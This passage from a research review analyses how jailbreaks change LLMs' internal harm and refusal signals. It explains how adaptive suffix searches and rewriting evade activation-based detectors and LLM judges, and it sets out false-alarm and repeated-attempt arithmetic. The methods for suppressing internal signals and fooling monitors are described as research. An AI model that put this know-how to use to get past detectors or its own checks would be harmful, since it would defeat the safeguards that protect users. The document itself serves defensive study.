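When a judge wrongly answers "harmless", its hidden states may or may not contain signs of the harm. In the probing experiment described earlier, two guard models labeled some encoded requests "safe" even though a probe found harmful content in their hidden states. Defenders can use such signs to detect harmful requests, but this gives attackers a reason to remove them.

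### A direction for harm and a direction for refusal

Each hidden state is a point in a space with several thousand dimensions, called activation space. As described earlier for harm, researchers find a direction by subtracting the average hidden state of prompts without a property from the average of prompts with it, at the same layer and token:

v = μ_with − μ_without

Suppose the space had only two dimensions, and that harmful requests averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2). The difference would be (4, 0), so only the first number separates the two sets. Researchers can score new requests along v, and they can also add v to the hidden states while the model runs, which is called steering, to see how the output changes.

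The subtraction picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets. If a model refuses all the harmful requests and answers all the harmless ones, the resulting direction mixes harm with refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B by using harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

The researchers read the hidden states at the last token of the user's message and at the last token of the whole input, which comes after the fixed markers that end the user's turn. These markers seem to matter for refusal. When the researchers removed them, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%, Llama 2's from 100% to 85%, and Qwen2's from 98% to 81%.

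Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at the end of the user's message mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the whole input, the hidden states grouped by whether the model would refuse. The researchers therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

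### Steering the answer to a question about harm

Steering harmless requests along either direction can make a model refuse them. On Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things.

Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after each request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A stronger signal of harm should now produce "Certainly", while a stronger tendency to refuse should produce "No". The results for Qwen2 were as follows:

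| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Steered along the harmfulness direction | Towards harm: changes to "Certainly" | Away from harm: changes to "No" |
| Steered along the refusal direction | Towards refusal: mostly stays "No" | Away from refusal: mostly stays "Certainly" |

This connects the internal harmfulness signal to the model's stated judgment. An attack that lowered the signal enough could make a model call a harmful request harmless, and that false judgment would reflect a change in the model's internal states.

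The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because the two interventions differed. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to every token, including the markers just before the answer, because adding it to the request alone had little effect. Adding it to those markers may simply push the model towards "No", or towards "Certainly" when the direction is reversed. Either push would leave the original answer in place, even if the refusal direction also affected the model's judgment of harm somewhat.

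The harmfulness direction is also an average over different kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues tried to make Qwen2 judge that requests involving hate, harassment or violence were harmless. A direction computed from that category succeeded on every request, the average over all categories on 52%, and a direction computed from political campaigning on 32%. A detector that uses a single averaged direction may therefore be worse at recognizing some kinds of harm.

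### What different jailbreaks change

Zhao and colleagues compared three kinds of jailbreak. Adversarial suffixes and prompt templates generally lowered the refusal signal but sometimes left the harmfulness signal high. Persuasion, which rewrites a request with arguments for complying, sometimes reversed the harmfulness signal, making the model's hidden states resemble those of harmless requests.

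In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found three patterns in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also measured the signals while the model wrote its answer, using separate directions computed from answers. DAN gives the model a persona with no rules, PAIR rewrites the request, and CodeAttack hides it in a programming task.

| Jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal during the answer |
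|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Lowered | Strong |
| PAIR | Lowered | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Lowered | Lowered | Weaker |

The PAIR result is puzzling because the model complied even though it scored high on the refusal direction. Such a score evidently does not guarantee a refusal. The result also conflicts with the paper's summary, which states that successful attacks suppress this direction while the model reads the prompt.

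The two studies agree that rewriting a request can lower the harm signal, while adding material around it may not. Xin and colleagues found a similar pattern in filters that read only the text, where heavily disguising a request reduced detection far more than adding a suffix did. In both cases, some of the drop may be correct, because a rewritten request can lose its harmful meaning. Zhao and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, so their persuasion results may include prompts that had become harmless.

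In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) controlled for the added material by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic, putting both into the same roleplay, and comparing the hidden states. In the successful attacks, the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests remained distinct at the request itself, but the difference shrank at the markers where the answer begins. When the researchers restored the difference at those markers, the models refused again. Because both requests were in the same roleplay, the difference at the request can't simply be a reaction to the roleplay.

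In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, made four small models start their answers with words of agreement. Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. For the requests that the models answered, a probe at the end of the prompt still gave average harm scores of 0.91 to 0.98 out of 1. The experiment shows that a model can comply with a request despite a strong harm signal. It doesn't test how robust that signal is, because the hidden states of the prompt don't depend on later text, so the attack could not have changed the scores.

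### The signal during the answer

With DAN and PAIR, the harm signal was strong while the model wrote its answer, even though PAIR had lowered it in the prompt. Chua and colleagues describe this as the model recognizing harmful content as it generates it. They computed the direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so a strong signal means that the hidden states resemble those of a model writing something harmful. The signal could help a detector whether or not it shows that the model knows the content is harmful.

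The signal may return because, once the model has written part of a harmful answer, that text becomes part of its input, often in plainer words than the request. A detector reading the hidden states would then have the same advantage as a guard that judges answers. CodeAttack's answers may stay partly in code, which could explain why the signal was weaker for that attack.

Chua and colleagues also trained models so that the harm and refusal signals would rise together on harmful inputs. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut PAIR's attack success rate from 47% to 6%, but it cut CodeAttack's only from 35% to 29%. They suggest that the training helped less against CodeAttack because its prompts produced almost no harm signal to strengthen.

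That explanation fits the results, but the fall in PAIR's success rate is weak evidence for it, because ordinary supervised training on the same data cut that rate slightly further, to 5%. However, ordinary training also raised CodeAttack's success rate to 46% and made the model refuse many more harmless requests. The researchers did not test attacks designed against their training method, and they say such tests are needed before anyone makes strong claims about deployment.

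### Turning the signal into a detector

Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard from the harmfulness signal. At each layer, it measures whether the hidden state h at the end of the user's message is more similar to the average for harmful requests or to the average for harmless ones:

s = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

It then averages s over the layers and flags the request if the result is positive. The table gives the percentage of successful jailbreaks that it flagged, with Llama Guard 3 for comparison.

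| Target | Detector | Suffix | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Latent Guard | 100 | 42 | 100 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 100 | 0 | 76 |
| Llama-3-8B | Latent Guard | 91 | 65 | 100 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 99 | 7 | 50 |
| Qwen2-7B | Latent Guard | 100 | 75 | 54 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 98 | 18 | 91 |

Latent Guard detected persuasion prompts much better than Llama Guard did, but it still missed between a quarter and more than half of them. It also correctly accepted 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that the target models had wrongly refused. Those requests were plainly worded, so we can't tell from them whether Latent Guard would flag a harmless request with an attack suffix.

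The detector can also fail without an attack. On OpenAI's moderation test set, the Qwen2 version caught only 20% to 51% of the harmful examples, depending on the category. After the researchers included a few similar examples in the harmful average, it caught 83% to 95%.

Zhao and colleagues attacked the models themselves by fine-tuning them on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but their internal harmfulness signal barely changed. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, by contrast, models lost most of their ability to judge harm in words after supervised fine-tuning. The studies used different models and training data, but together they suggest that a model's stated judgment of harm may fail while an internal signal remains.

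### Attacks on internal detectors

None of the jailbreaks in the Latent Guard test targeted the detector, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues attacked four detectors that read a model's internals. They assumed an attacker who has the model's parameters and knows exactly how the detector works. For each detector, they searched for suffixes that would both make the target model comply and keep the detector's score low. They then did the same with their own detector, MTK.

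The table gives the percentage of attack prompts that each detector flagged. The researchers set the detectors to flag about 5% of harmless prompts, and in the adaptive test they flagged between 3% and 9%. The figures for ordinary suffixes appear to come from attacks on Llama 2 that targeted only refusal.

| Detector | What it uses | Ordinary suffixes | Adaptive, Llama 2 | Adaptive, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
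| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a refusal direction | 83 | 4 | 0 |
| SaP | Whether one layer's hidden state is in a "safe" region | 73 | 0 | 0 |
| HSF | A small classifier on the last tokens | 38 | 28 | 0 |
| GradSafe | The model's gradients | 71 | 12 | 0 |
| MTK | Changes in a prompt's nearest neighbours across layers | 95 | 76 | 85 |

On Vicuna, none of the four existing detectors caught anything, and the target complied with 81% to 92% of the requests. The product formula gives HiddenDetect combined evasion scores of 0.78 on Llama 2 and 0.90 on Vicuna. Because the detector missed almost everything, these scores are close to the true joint success rates whether or not the two failures are independent. The bounds given earlier put the true rate between 0.77 and 0.81 on Llama 2 and at exactly 0.90 on Vicuna.

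Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker can hide harmful processing in parts of the network that a detector does not monitor. Even a fairly strict condition on one layer leaves an attacker many options, because a hidden state has thousands of dimensions. SaP, for example, requires the hidden state to satisfy several conditions at once, but the search still found prompts that satisfied them all.

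### Why MTK held up better

MTK compares a prompt with a reference collection of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. At each layer, it ranks the collection by distance from the new prompt and records the ranks of the nearest harmless prompts. A typical harmless prompt stays close to other harmless prompts at every layer, whereas a jailbreak tends to start near harmful prompts and move towards harmless ones in later layers. MTK flags a prompt if its sequence of ranks is unusual for a harmless prompt.

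This makes MTK harder to attack with gradients. A small change in a hidden state usually leaves the ranking unchanged, so the search often has no gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues instead tried three substitute objectives based on distances to the reference prompts. The table shows the results for the main one.

But the attacks on the other detectors targeted the scores those detectors actually used, while the attacks on MTK targeted approximations chosen by its designers. A better approximation might make the attack more effective. Even in the designers' own results on Llama 2, another objective reached a combined evasion score of 0.19, higher than the 0.17 in the main comparison.

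The samples may also have been small. In a series of nine runs of the main attack on Llama 2, every detection rate is a rounded multiple of 1/21, so each run may have used only about 21 prompts. If so, the 76% is 16 of 21 prompts, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 89%.

It is also unclear how much of MTK's success comes from recognizing harm, since it responds to any unusual path through the layers. MTK flagged only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, but its reference collection included similar prompts. A harmless request with a tuned suffix might also follow an unusual path.

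### From the refusal direction to the harmfulness direction

HiddenDetect measures how similar a model's internal state at the last input token is to a direction associated with refusal. An attacker who wants the model to comply already has a reason to suppress refusal, which also helps evade the detector. Ordinary suffixes did not suppress the refusal signal enough to escape detection, but a search aimed at that signal did. This shows that an attacker can hide the refusal signal, but it does not show whether the harmfulness signal would survive a similar attack.

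In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) attacked a defence that measures a "toxic" signal and a "jailbreak" signal and flags a prompt only when both are high. Like the harmfulness direction, the toxic signal comes from comparing harmful and harmless prompts. They pushed this signal below the detector's threshold and reached an average attack success rate of 46% on Llama-3-8B, in settings where the defence's designers had reported 0%.

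However, JBShield measures the toxic signal at the last token of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly refusal. The attack was also explicitly designed to suppress refusal, so it's unclear from the result which of the two signals fell. Derya and Sunar's replacement detector has the same limitation, since it combines measurements of the refusal direction from several layers and tokens. Their best attack on this detector used full knowledge of its design, succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as much computation. They attribute the difference to a conflict between suppressing refusal and keeping all the measurements similar to those of a harmless prompt. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that a model's middle layers still respond to harmful content when a jailbreak succeeds, but its detector also measures the response along a refusal direction.

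Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested a probe trained to detect harm instead of refusal. They put both harmful and harmless prompts into jailbreak templates during training, so that the probe could not rely on the templates. The probe also separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with closely matched wording. In Falcon-Mamba-7B, whose architecture differs from that of most current models, it flagged all 100 prompts from a suffix search that targeted the defence, and the attack's success rate was 1%.

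That is the best result for a harm signal under an adaptive attack, but the attack was weak, succeeding on only 15% of requests even without the defence. A probe that reacted to any tuned suffix, rather than to harm, would also have flagged all 100 prompts. The same attack did weaken the detector in a transformer, the architecture that nearly all the other models here use.

No one appears to have published an adaptive attack on the harmfulness direction, read at the end of the user's message as Zhao and colleagues do. Such an attack could plausibly succeed. Persuasion and CodeAttack already lower the harm signal without being optimized to do so, and under CodeAttack, a model can still carry out a request whose harm signal is low. The signal is also read at a position in text that the attacker writes. However, a prompt that removes the signal may also remove the harmful meaning, which would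 make the answer of little use to the attacker.

Most of these attacks require the target model's parameters. Anthropic's production guard includes a detector that reads Claude's hidden states, but the people who attacked it did not have the parameters and could not compute gradients through the detector. The single high-risk vulnerability they found and the near-total failures on Vicuna therefore come from attackers with very different levels of access.

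## Is self-judgment harder to fool than refusal?

The attacks described so far differ in their targets, search methods and access to parameters, so their success rates do not show whether a model's refusal or its self-judgment is harder to fool. A fair test would use one model and one set of requests. It would attack refusal alone, judgment alone and both together, and measure refusal and judgment each time.

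The main comparison would be between how often refusal fails when the attacker targets only refusal and how often judgment fails when the attacker targets only judgment. The other measurements would show whether attacking one also weakens the other, and how much harder it is to defeat both.

### Equal effort

The attacker should put the same effort into attacking refusal and self-judgment, but effort is hard to equalize. A verdict can be a single word, while an answer may run to hundreds, so the attacker can make many more tries against self-judgment in the same computing time. Allowing the same number of tries would hide that advantage, so a tester should report both tries and computing time. Researchers have also spent years improving attacks on refusal and very little time on attacks against self-judgment, so a search method may suit refusal better even when both attacks get the same computing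 time.

The two defences also need similar false alarm rates, measured on harmless requests with the same suffixes or disguises as the harmful ones. People should check the answers, since attacks can fool automatic scorers too.

### What published experiments cover

Brown and colleagues come closest to this design. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused and the percentage it flagged when judging them. The last row is for their weighted-sum attack.

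| Attack aimed at | Vicuna refuses | Vicuna flags | Llama 2 refuses | Llama 2 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Refusal alone | 5 | 100 | 55 | 100 |
| Judgment alone | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Both | 19 | 31 | 73 | 0 |

The researchers tuned suffixes for the judge alone, but their main results cover those suffixes only as parts of joint attacks. The 100% detection rates under the refusal-only attack are also hard to interpret, because both models also flagged every harmless request that had a tuned suffix.

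The joint attacks still set a minimum for the empty row, because the best suffix for fooling only the judge must work at least as often as any suffix that also had to produce compliance. Under the joint attacks, the judge passed up to 95% of harmful requests for Vicuna and up to 100% for Llama 2. The highest compliance rates in the researchers' main results were 95% for Vicuna and 63% for Llama 2. On these two models, self-judgment of a request seems to have been no harder to fool than refusal, and on Llama 2 it was probably easier. The compliance rates count every answer without a stock refusal phrase, so they may overstate how often refusal failed.

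This comparison relies on a few searches on models from 2023, and it covers only judges that saw just the request. Under the most successful joint attacks, judges that saw both the request and the answer also missed most of the exchanges in which the model had complied (49 of 57 for Vicuna and 37 of 63 for Llama 2).

Results for newer models are partial. SelfGrader's adaptive tests cover self-judgment by Llama 3, though the model may have been detecting the suffixes instead of the harm. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) attacks several judges with the same altered texts. It covers judgment thoroughly, with 50 attack variants and 100 examples per condition, but has no target model and therefore no refusals to compare.

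### A fixed question

One reason to expect self-judgment to be harder to fool than refusal is that the defender writes the judge's question and the attacker cannot change it. When a model answers a user, the user's message sets the task.

The benefit depends heavily on how the defender words the question. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that changing only the prompt template can shift a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. SelfGrader's judge let through far more ordinary jailbreaks when its instructions did not include graded examples. If the question is fixed, an attacker who knows it can also tune attacks against it.

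How easily a judge is fooled also depends on the kind of harm. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, one set of altered texts never got past Jev when it screened requests, but got past it for 19% to 29% of the phishing emails it otherwise flagged. Llama Guard 3 missed 62% of the phishing it normally caught when the text included a statement about being a training example. The same statement made Prompt Guard 2, another purpose-built classifier, more likely to flag the text. Robustness measured for one judge and one kind of harm is therefore weak evidence of robustness for other judges or other harms.

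### No pull towards helpfulness

Developers train assistants to do what users ask, and many jailbreaks exploit this by making compliance look like the helpful response. A model acting as a judge isn't asked to fulfil the user's request, so the helpful response is an accurate verdict.

Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, tested a form of self-judgment that supports this idea. Their system pauses the model every 32 tokens and has it complete a sentence about whether the text so far is harmless or harmful. If "harmful" is the more probable word, the system goes back to the last point that passed the check and tries again. This cut the attack success rate from 77.5% to 5.9% on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 44.4% to 3.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has not had extensive safety training, the rate fell from 89.7% to 5.6%.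 A model can therefore make useful judgments of harm without much training to refuse. However, the attacks were standard ones that did not target the check.

A model judging a harmful task may not be drawn to help with it, but it still follows instructions, and an attacker can put instructions in the text it judges. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, the strongest attack on model judges, which combines several simpler tricks, succeeded nearly 95% of the time. Those tests cover tasks such as scoring translations, so the rate for harm judges could be quite different. Some prompt injections got past SelfDefend's tuned judges, but a plea for a "safe" verdict barely affected the judges that Eiras and colleagues tested.

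### Hiding the request

Showing the judge only the answer should also help, because the attacker then has less control over what the judge reads.

In Brown and colleagues' adaptive test, however, joint success was more than three times as high when the judge saw only the answer as when it also saw the request. The attack needed the target to include text aimed at the judge in its answer. Vicuna did this in 82% of attempts against the answer-only judge, but Llama 2 did so in only 29%, which probably limited the attack more than the judge's robustness did. Hiding the request from the judge therefore works best when the target is unlikely to pass along the attacker's text, but developers train models to follow users' instructions.

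The judge given both the request and the answer probably did better because a plainly harmful request is strong evidence that the answer is harmful. That advantage would shrink if the attacker also disguised the request.

### A verdict and a whole answer

The main reason to expect self-judgment to be easier to fool than refusal is that a verdict is short. An attacker can succeed by changing one word of the judge's output, whereas a jailbreak has to make the target produce a complete and useful answer.

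*Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) tests judges that choose between two answers. It compares suffixes tuned to change the judge's final verdict with suffixes tuned to change its written justification. The verdict attack changed the judge's choice more than 30% of the time, the justification attack 15% to 17%, and a simple hand-written attack about 5%. The judges were not assessing harm, but the result suggests that a search can target a short output more easily than a long one.

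A short verdict also gives the attacker's search an exact objective, which is to raise the probability of the word "safe". Attacks on refusal usually have to use a substitute objective. Rando and colleagues point out that many searches raise the probability that the answer begins with agreement, which does not guarantee that the rest is harmful or useful.

In practice, the difference may be smaller. Phan and colleagues cite research showing that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. If a model that has started to comply usually continues, a jailbreak also only has to change a short piece of text.

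A defender can also require an answer to pass several checks. In Phan and colleagues' system, an answer of 320 tokens goes through about ten checks, and the attacker has to get past all of them. Each check covers much of the same text as the others, so wording that fools one will often fool the next. More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers and the errors were independent, ten checks together would flag almost 10%.

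### False alarms when harm is rare

Most people who use an assistant ask for nothing harmful, which limits how strict any defence can be. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 prompts are harmful, or one in 1,000. The remaining 99,900 prompts produce these numbers of false alarms:

| False alarm rate | False alarms | False alarms for each harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 50 |
| 1% | 999 | 10 |
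| 0.1% | 100 | 1 |

With a 5% false alarm rate and a 90% detection rate, the judge would flag 5,085 prompts, of which 90, or fewer than one in 50, would be harmful. A researcher may consider a 5% false alarm rate reasonable for an experiment, but a company that blocked every flagged prompt would mostly block harmless ones.

The same arithmetic applies to refusal, because a model that refuses 5% of harmless requests turns away just as many people. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) gives figures for both kinds of defence on Llama 2 and Vicuna. The refusal defence sampled ten answers to each prompt and rejected the prompt if most of them were refusals. The self-judgment defence, Erase-Check, had the model judge the prompt and up to 109 shortened versions of it, and rejected the prompt if the model flagged any of them. The detection rates are averages over six kinds of jailbreak.

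| Model | Defence | Jailbreaks rejected | Harmless prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Repeated refusal | 70% | 1% |
| Llama 2 | Erase-Check | 87% | 99% |
| Vicuna | Repeated refusal | 30% | 1% |
| Vicuna | Erase-Check | 91% | 86% |

Llama 2 with Erase-Check rejected a larger share of harmless prompts than of jailbreaks, so its judgments were useless, even though self-judgment seemed much stronger than refusal on the jailbreaks alone. The number of checks may explain much of the false alarm rate. If a single check had a false alarm rate of only 2%, 110 independent checks would together flag 89% of harmless prompts. The comparison is therefore evidence against this way of using self-judgment, and a single judgment might do much better.

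### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts are independent and each has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 87%. To keep that chance below 5%, a defence would have to keep the success rate per attempt to about 0.05%. The same calculation applies whether success means getting past refusal, a judge or both at once.

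Small experiments cannot establish rates this low. If a judge catches all 100 attacks in a test, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A 2% success rate could mean that every request has a small chance of working on each attempt, or that 2% of requests always work and the others never do. In the second case, the success rate after 100 attempts is still 2%. Testers can tell which is closer to the truth by trying each request many times and reporting how the success rate changes with the number of attempts.

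Repeated attempts can also expose an attacker. If a judge has a 1% false alarm rate and catches 90% of attacks, 100 prompts would produce about one flag for a harmless user and about 90 for an attacker. A company can suspend accounts that collect many flags, and it can count refusals in the same way. This doesn't help with an open-weight model that judges itself, because the attacker can run all the failed attempts privately on a copy.

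### When an adaptive attack fails

An attack may fail because the defence is robust or because the search was weak. It can be difficult to tell which, as with Hu and colleagues' own defence, Gradient Cuff. It starts with the repeated-refusal test described above. For prompts that pass, it makes small random changes to the numbers representing the prompt's words and measures how sharply the model's refusal rate changes. The rate tends to change more sharply for jailbreaks than for harmless prompts, so Gradient Cuff rejects a prompt when the change exceeds a threshold. Both steps use the model's refusals, not its judgment of whether a prompt is harmful.

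The researchers adapted three attacks to this defence. The table gives the percentage of attack prompts that the defended model rejected, with the threshold set to allow about 5% false alarms.

| Attack | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, adaptive | Vicuna, ordinary | Vicuna, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 99 | 99 | 89 | 88 |
| TAP | 95 | 90 | 57 | 56 |
| PAIR | 77 | 78 | 69 | 36 |

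Adapting the gradient search made almost no difference. The adapted search looked for suffixes that would work on slightly altered copies of the prompt as well as the original, which should make the refusal rate change less sharply. The median measured sharpness fell from 876 to 636 on Vicuna and from 1,013 to 930 on Llama 2, but the thresholds were 131 and 429, so most prompts were still far above them.

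Hu and colleagues call the defence robust to this attack, but they also write that the added requirement made it much harder for the search to converge. The measurements fit two explanations. Any suffix that defeats refusal may have to leave the model close to refusing, in which case the defence exploits a real weakness of such attacks. Alternatively, a better search might have kept reducing the sharpness until the prompts passed.

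PAIR, an attack that needs no gradients, did better against Vicuna, where its adaptive version cut the rejection rate from 69% to 36%. This shows that some prompts get past both refusal and the detector, so the failure of the gradient search did not show that the defence was robust in general. Some of these prompts may have lost their harmful meaning, since the researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. No adaptive attack did much better on Llama 2, so both explanations remain open for that model.

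Running the search for longer would show whether it was still improving when it stopped. Another check is to weaken the defence, for example by raising the threshold, and see whether the attack then succeeds. If it still fails, its failure against the full defence is little evidence that the defence is robust. Rando and colleagues explain that such failures are common with language models because text changes in discrete steps, the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited, and automated searches often do little better than random ones. Human experts still find many of the best attacks.

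In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 recent defences with adaptive attacks. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most of them had found rates near zero.

The same doubt applies to adaptive tests of self-judgment and of detectors that read internal states. If a search defeats refusal but not self-judgment, the judgment may be harder to fool, or the search may work better against refusal because researchers developed it for that task.

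### Judges that reason before the verdict

Some recent judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. This could make them harder to fool, because the attacker has to influence a longer process instead of one word, but it could also give the attacker more text to influence.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same small Llama model to judge harm with and without written reasoning. Both versions had an F1 score of 81.4. Na also probed a reasoning judge's hidden states, and the probe's confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both early in the reasoning and at the verdict. When Na had the judge reason again from the start, the verdict changed for only 5% of inputs.

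Na concludes that the judge mostly justifies a verdict it has already reached. The probe result is stronger evidence for this than the judge's consistency across repeated reasoning, since a judge that reasoned carefully would also tend to reach the same verdict each time. If Na is right, an attack that distorts the judge's initial assessment would usually distort its verdict too, and the reasoning would add little protection. This prediction is untested, because Na measured robustness to mislabeled training data, not to attacks.

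Reasoning may also make a judge less useful when few false alarms are allowed. In Na's tests, with the false alarm rate held at 1%, a small classifier without reasoning caught 44.8% of harmful texts, and a reasoning judge caught 10.1%. In the earlier example with 100,000 prompts, they would catch about 45 and 10 of the 100 harmful ones, each with 999 false alarms. The two judges had different architectures, so reasoning may not be the whole cause of the gap. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning improves a detector's overall accuracy but can reduce the share of harmful inputs it catches when the false alarm rate must stay low.

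Tests of reasoning judges under attack mostly use fixed sets of prompts. *RealGuard* (2026) presents a judge that reasons in its hidden states instead of in words, and tests it on 3,095 adversarial examples from existing test sets. The reasoning model o3 was the strongest usable filter in Xin and colleagues' tests, but they did not tune any attack against it. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* does attack some judges specialized in reasoning, but it mostly tests how well judges score answer quality.

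More evidence from adaptive attacks is available on refusal by reasoning models. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports attack success above 90% against several families of reasoning models, including gpt-oss and Qwen3, whose refusal rates had been nearly perfect. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) finds that the effect of reasoning depends on both the training and the attack. Models that learned to reason from examples resisted gradient-searched suffixes better than models trained by reinforcement learning without reasoning, but resisted PAIR less well. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason resisted both attacks best.

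No one appears to have run adaptive attacks on both the refusals and the harm judgments of the same reasoning model. The models in *Strong but Brittle* would suit such a test because their parameters are public and attacks on their refusals already exist.

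## What attackable recognition does to arguments from recognition

Researchers have used models' ability to recognize harm to draw conclusions about what models understand, how to defend them, and whether more capable models will be harder to misuse. Most of the evidence comes from judgments that nobody tried to manipulate. Joint attacks weaken all of these conclusions, but to different degrees, because each depends on recognition in a different way.

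### Does the model know the request is harmful?

Several papers describe recognition as knowledge. Phute and colleagues claim in their subtitle that models "know they are being tricked", and say their filter relies on a model's "understanding" of the word "harmful". Ding, Kuang and colleagues called their paper *Why Not Act on What You Know?* Zhao and colleagues write that some jailbreaks reduce refusal signals "without suppressing the model's internal belief of harmfulness".

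None of these papers sets out the reasoning in full. A reconstruction of the knowledge argument looks like this:

1. When someone asks separately, the model labels the jailbreak harmful.
2. A correct label shows that the model knows the request is harmful.
3. The model still has this knowledge while it complies.
4. Therefore, the jailbreak did not work because of a failure of understanding.

An argument from recognition starts from the premise that the model correctly labeled a request as harmful, and a joint attack removes that label. Under the refusal-only attack by Brown and colleagues, Vicuna flagged every request it complied with, so the premise held. Under their weighted-sum attack, it complied with 57 of the 100 requests without flagging them, so the premise fails for those.

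The argument therefore gives no reason to think Vicuna understood those 57 requests, though it may have. The attack also doesn't change the model's judgments of other prompts, since a model that flags one jailbreak will still flag it after someone finds another that it judges harmless. But joint attacks do rule out the general claim that models recognize the jailbreaks they fall for.

Even a correct label can be weak evidence that the model recognized the harm. As the tests with harmless requests showed, a judge may flag a prompt because of a strange suffix.

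It is also uncertain whether the knowledge is present during compliance, because the model reads different text when it judges. Chowdhury and colleagues measured this for roleplay jailbreaks. Let r be the average difference between the hidden states for harmful requests and for matched harmless ones, and let δ be the same difference once both are inside a roleplay. They compute

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

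A ρ near 1 means that the roleplay left the original difference intact, and a ρ near 0 means that the roleplay removed it. If r were (4, 0) and δ were (3, 1), ρ would be 12/16, or 0.75. In successful attacks on three model families, ρ stayed high at the request but fell where the answer begins, so the model still contained information about the harm while it complied.

Chua and colleagues found a harm signal during harmful answers, which supports the same conclusion, and they report a similar arrangement of harm and refusal signals in five model families. Persuasion is a harder case for the knowledge argument because it sometimes reverses the harm signal. A model might correctly label a persuasive prompt as harmful in a new conversation but not represent it as harmful while answering it.

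Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is ambiguous. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two explanations for why jailbreaks work. In competing objectives, a prompt puts a model's training to be helpful and follow instructions in conflict with its safety training. In mismatched generalization, a model has learned a skill, such as reading an encoding, that its safety training did not cover. A model that answers an encoded request must have understood what the request said, but it may not have recognized that the request was harmful.

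### Fooled, but not ignorant

A false verdict does not prove ignorance. Someone shown two equal lines, drawn so that one looks longer, may judge them wrongly and still know what "longer" means. A defender of the knowledge argument could say that a model fooled by a joint attack may likewise still know what "harmful" means.

This reply works for general knowledge. Vicuna and Llama 2 flagged all 100 harmful requests when they were worded plainly, so the models had the knowledge that such requests are harmful. An attack prompt can't erase that knowledge, because it doesn't change the model's parameters.

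However, the knowledge argument concerns a particular prompt. A person fooled by the lines knows about length in general but does not know that these two lines are equal. Someone who has measured them knows this and will answer correctly, even though the lines still look unequal. The argument holds only if the model knows the right answer for the particular prompt, as the person who measured the lines does, but unlike that person still gives the wrong one.

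A false "harmless" verdict could therefore have any of these causes:

- Missing knowledge: the model does not know that this sort of request is harmful, even in plain words.
- Missed harm: the model knows that the plain request is harmful but does not detect the harm in the attack prompt.
- Manipulated verdict: the model detects the harm in the attack prompt but still answers "harmless".

Only a manipulated verdict would support the claim that the model knew the attack prompt was harmful. The cause of the wrong verdict also matters to developers. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction for guard models that pass encoded requests. They argue that training a guard on more verdicts can help if it recovers the harmful content and still passes it, but not if it never recovers the content, because it then has nothing to base a better decision on.

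### Finding the cause of a false verdict

The following tests could help tell these causes apart. No one appears to have run all of them on prompts from a joint attack.

| Test | Missing knowledge | Missed harm | Manipulated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the plain request | "Harmless" | "Harmful" | "Harmful" |
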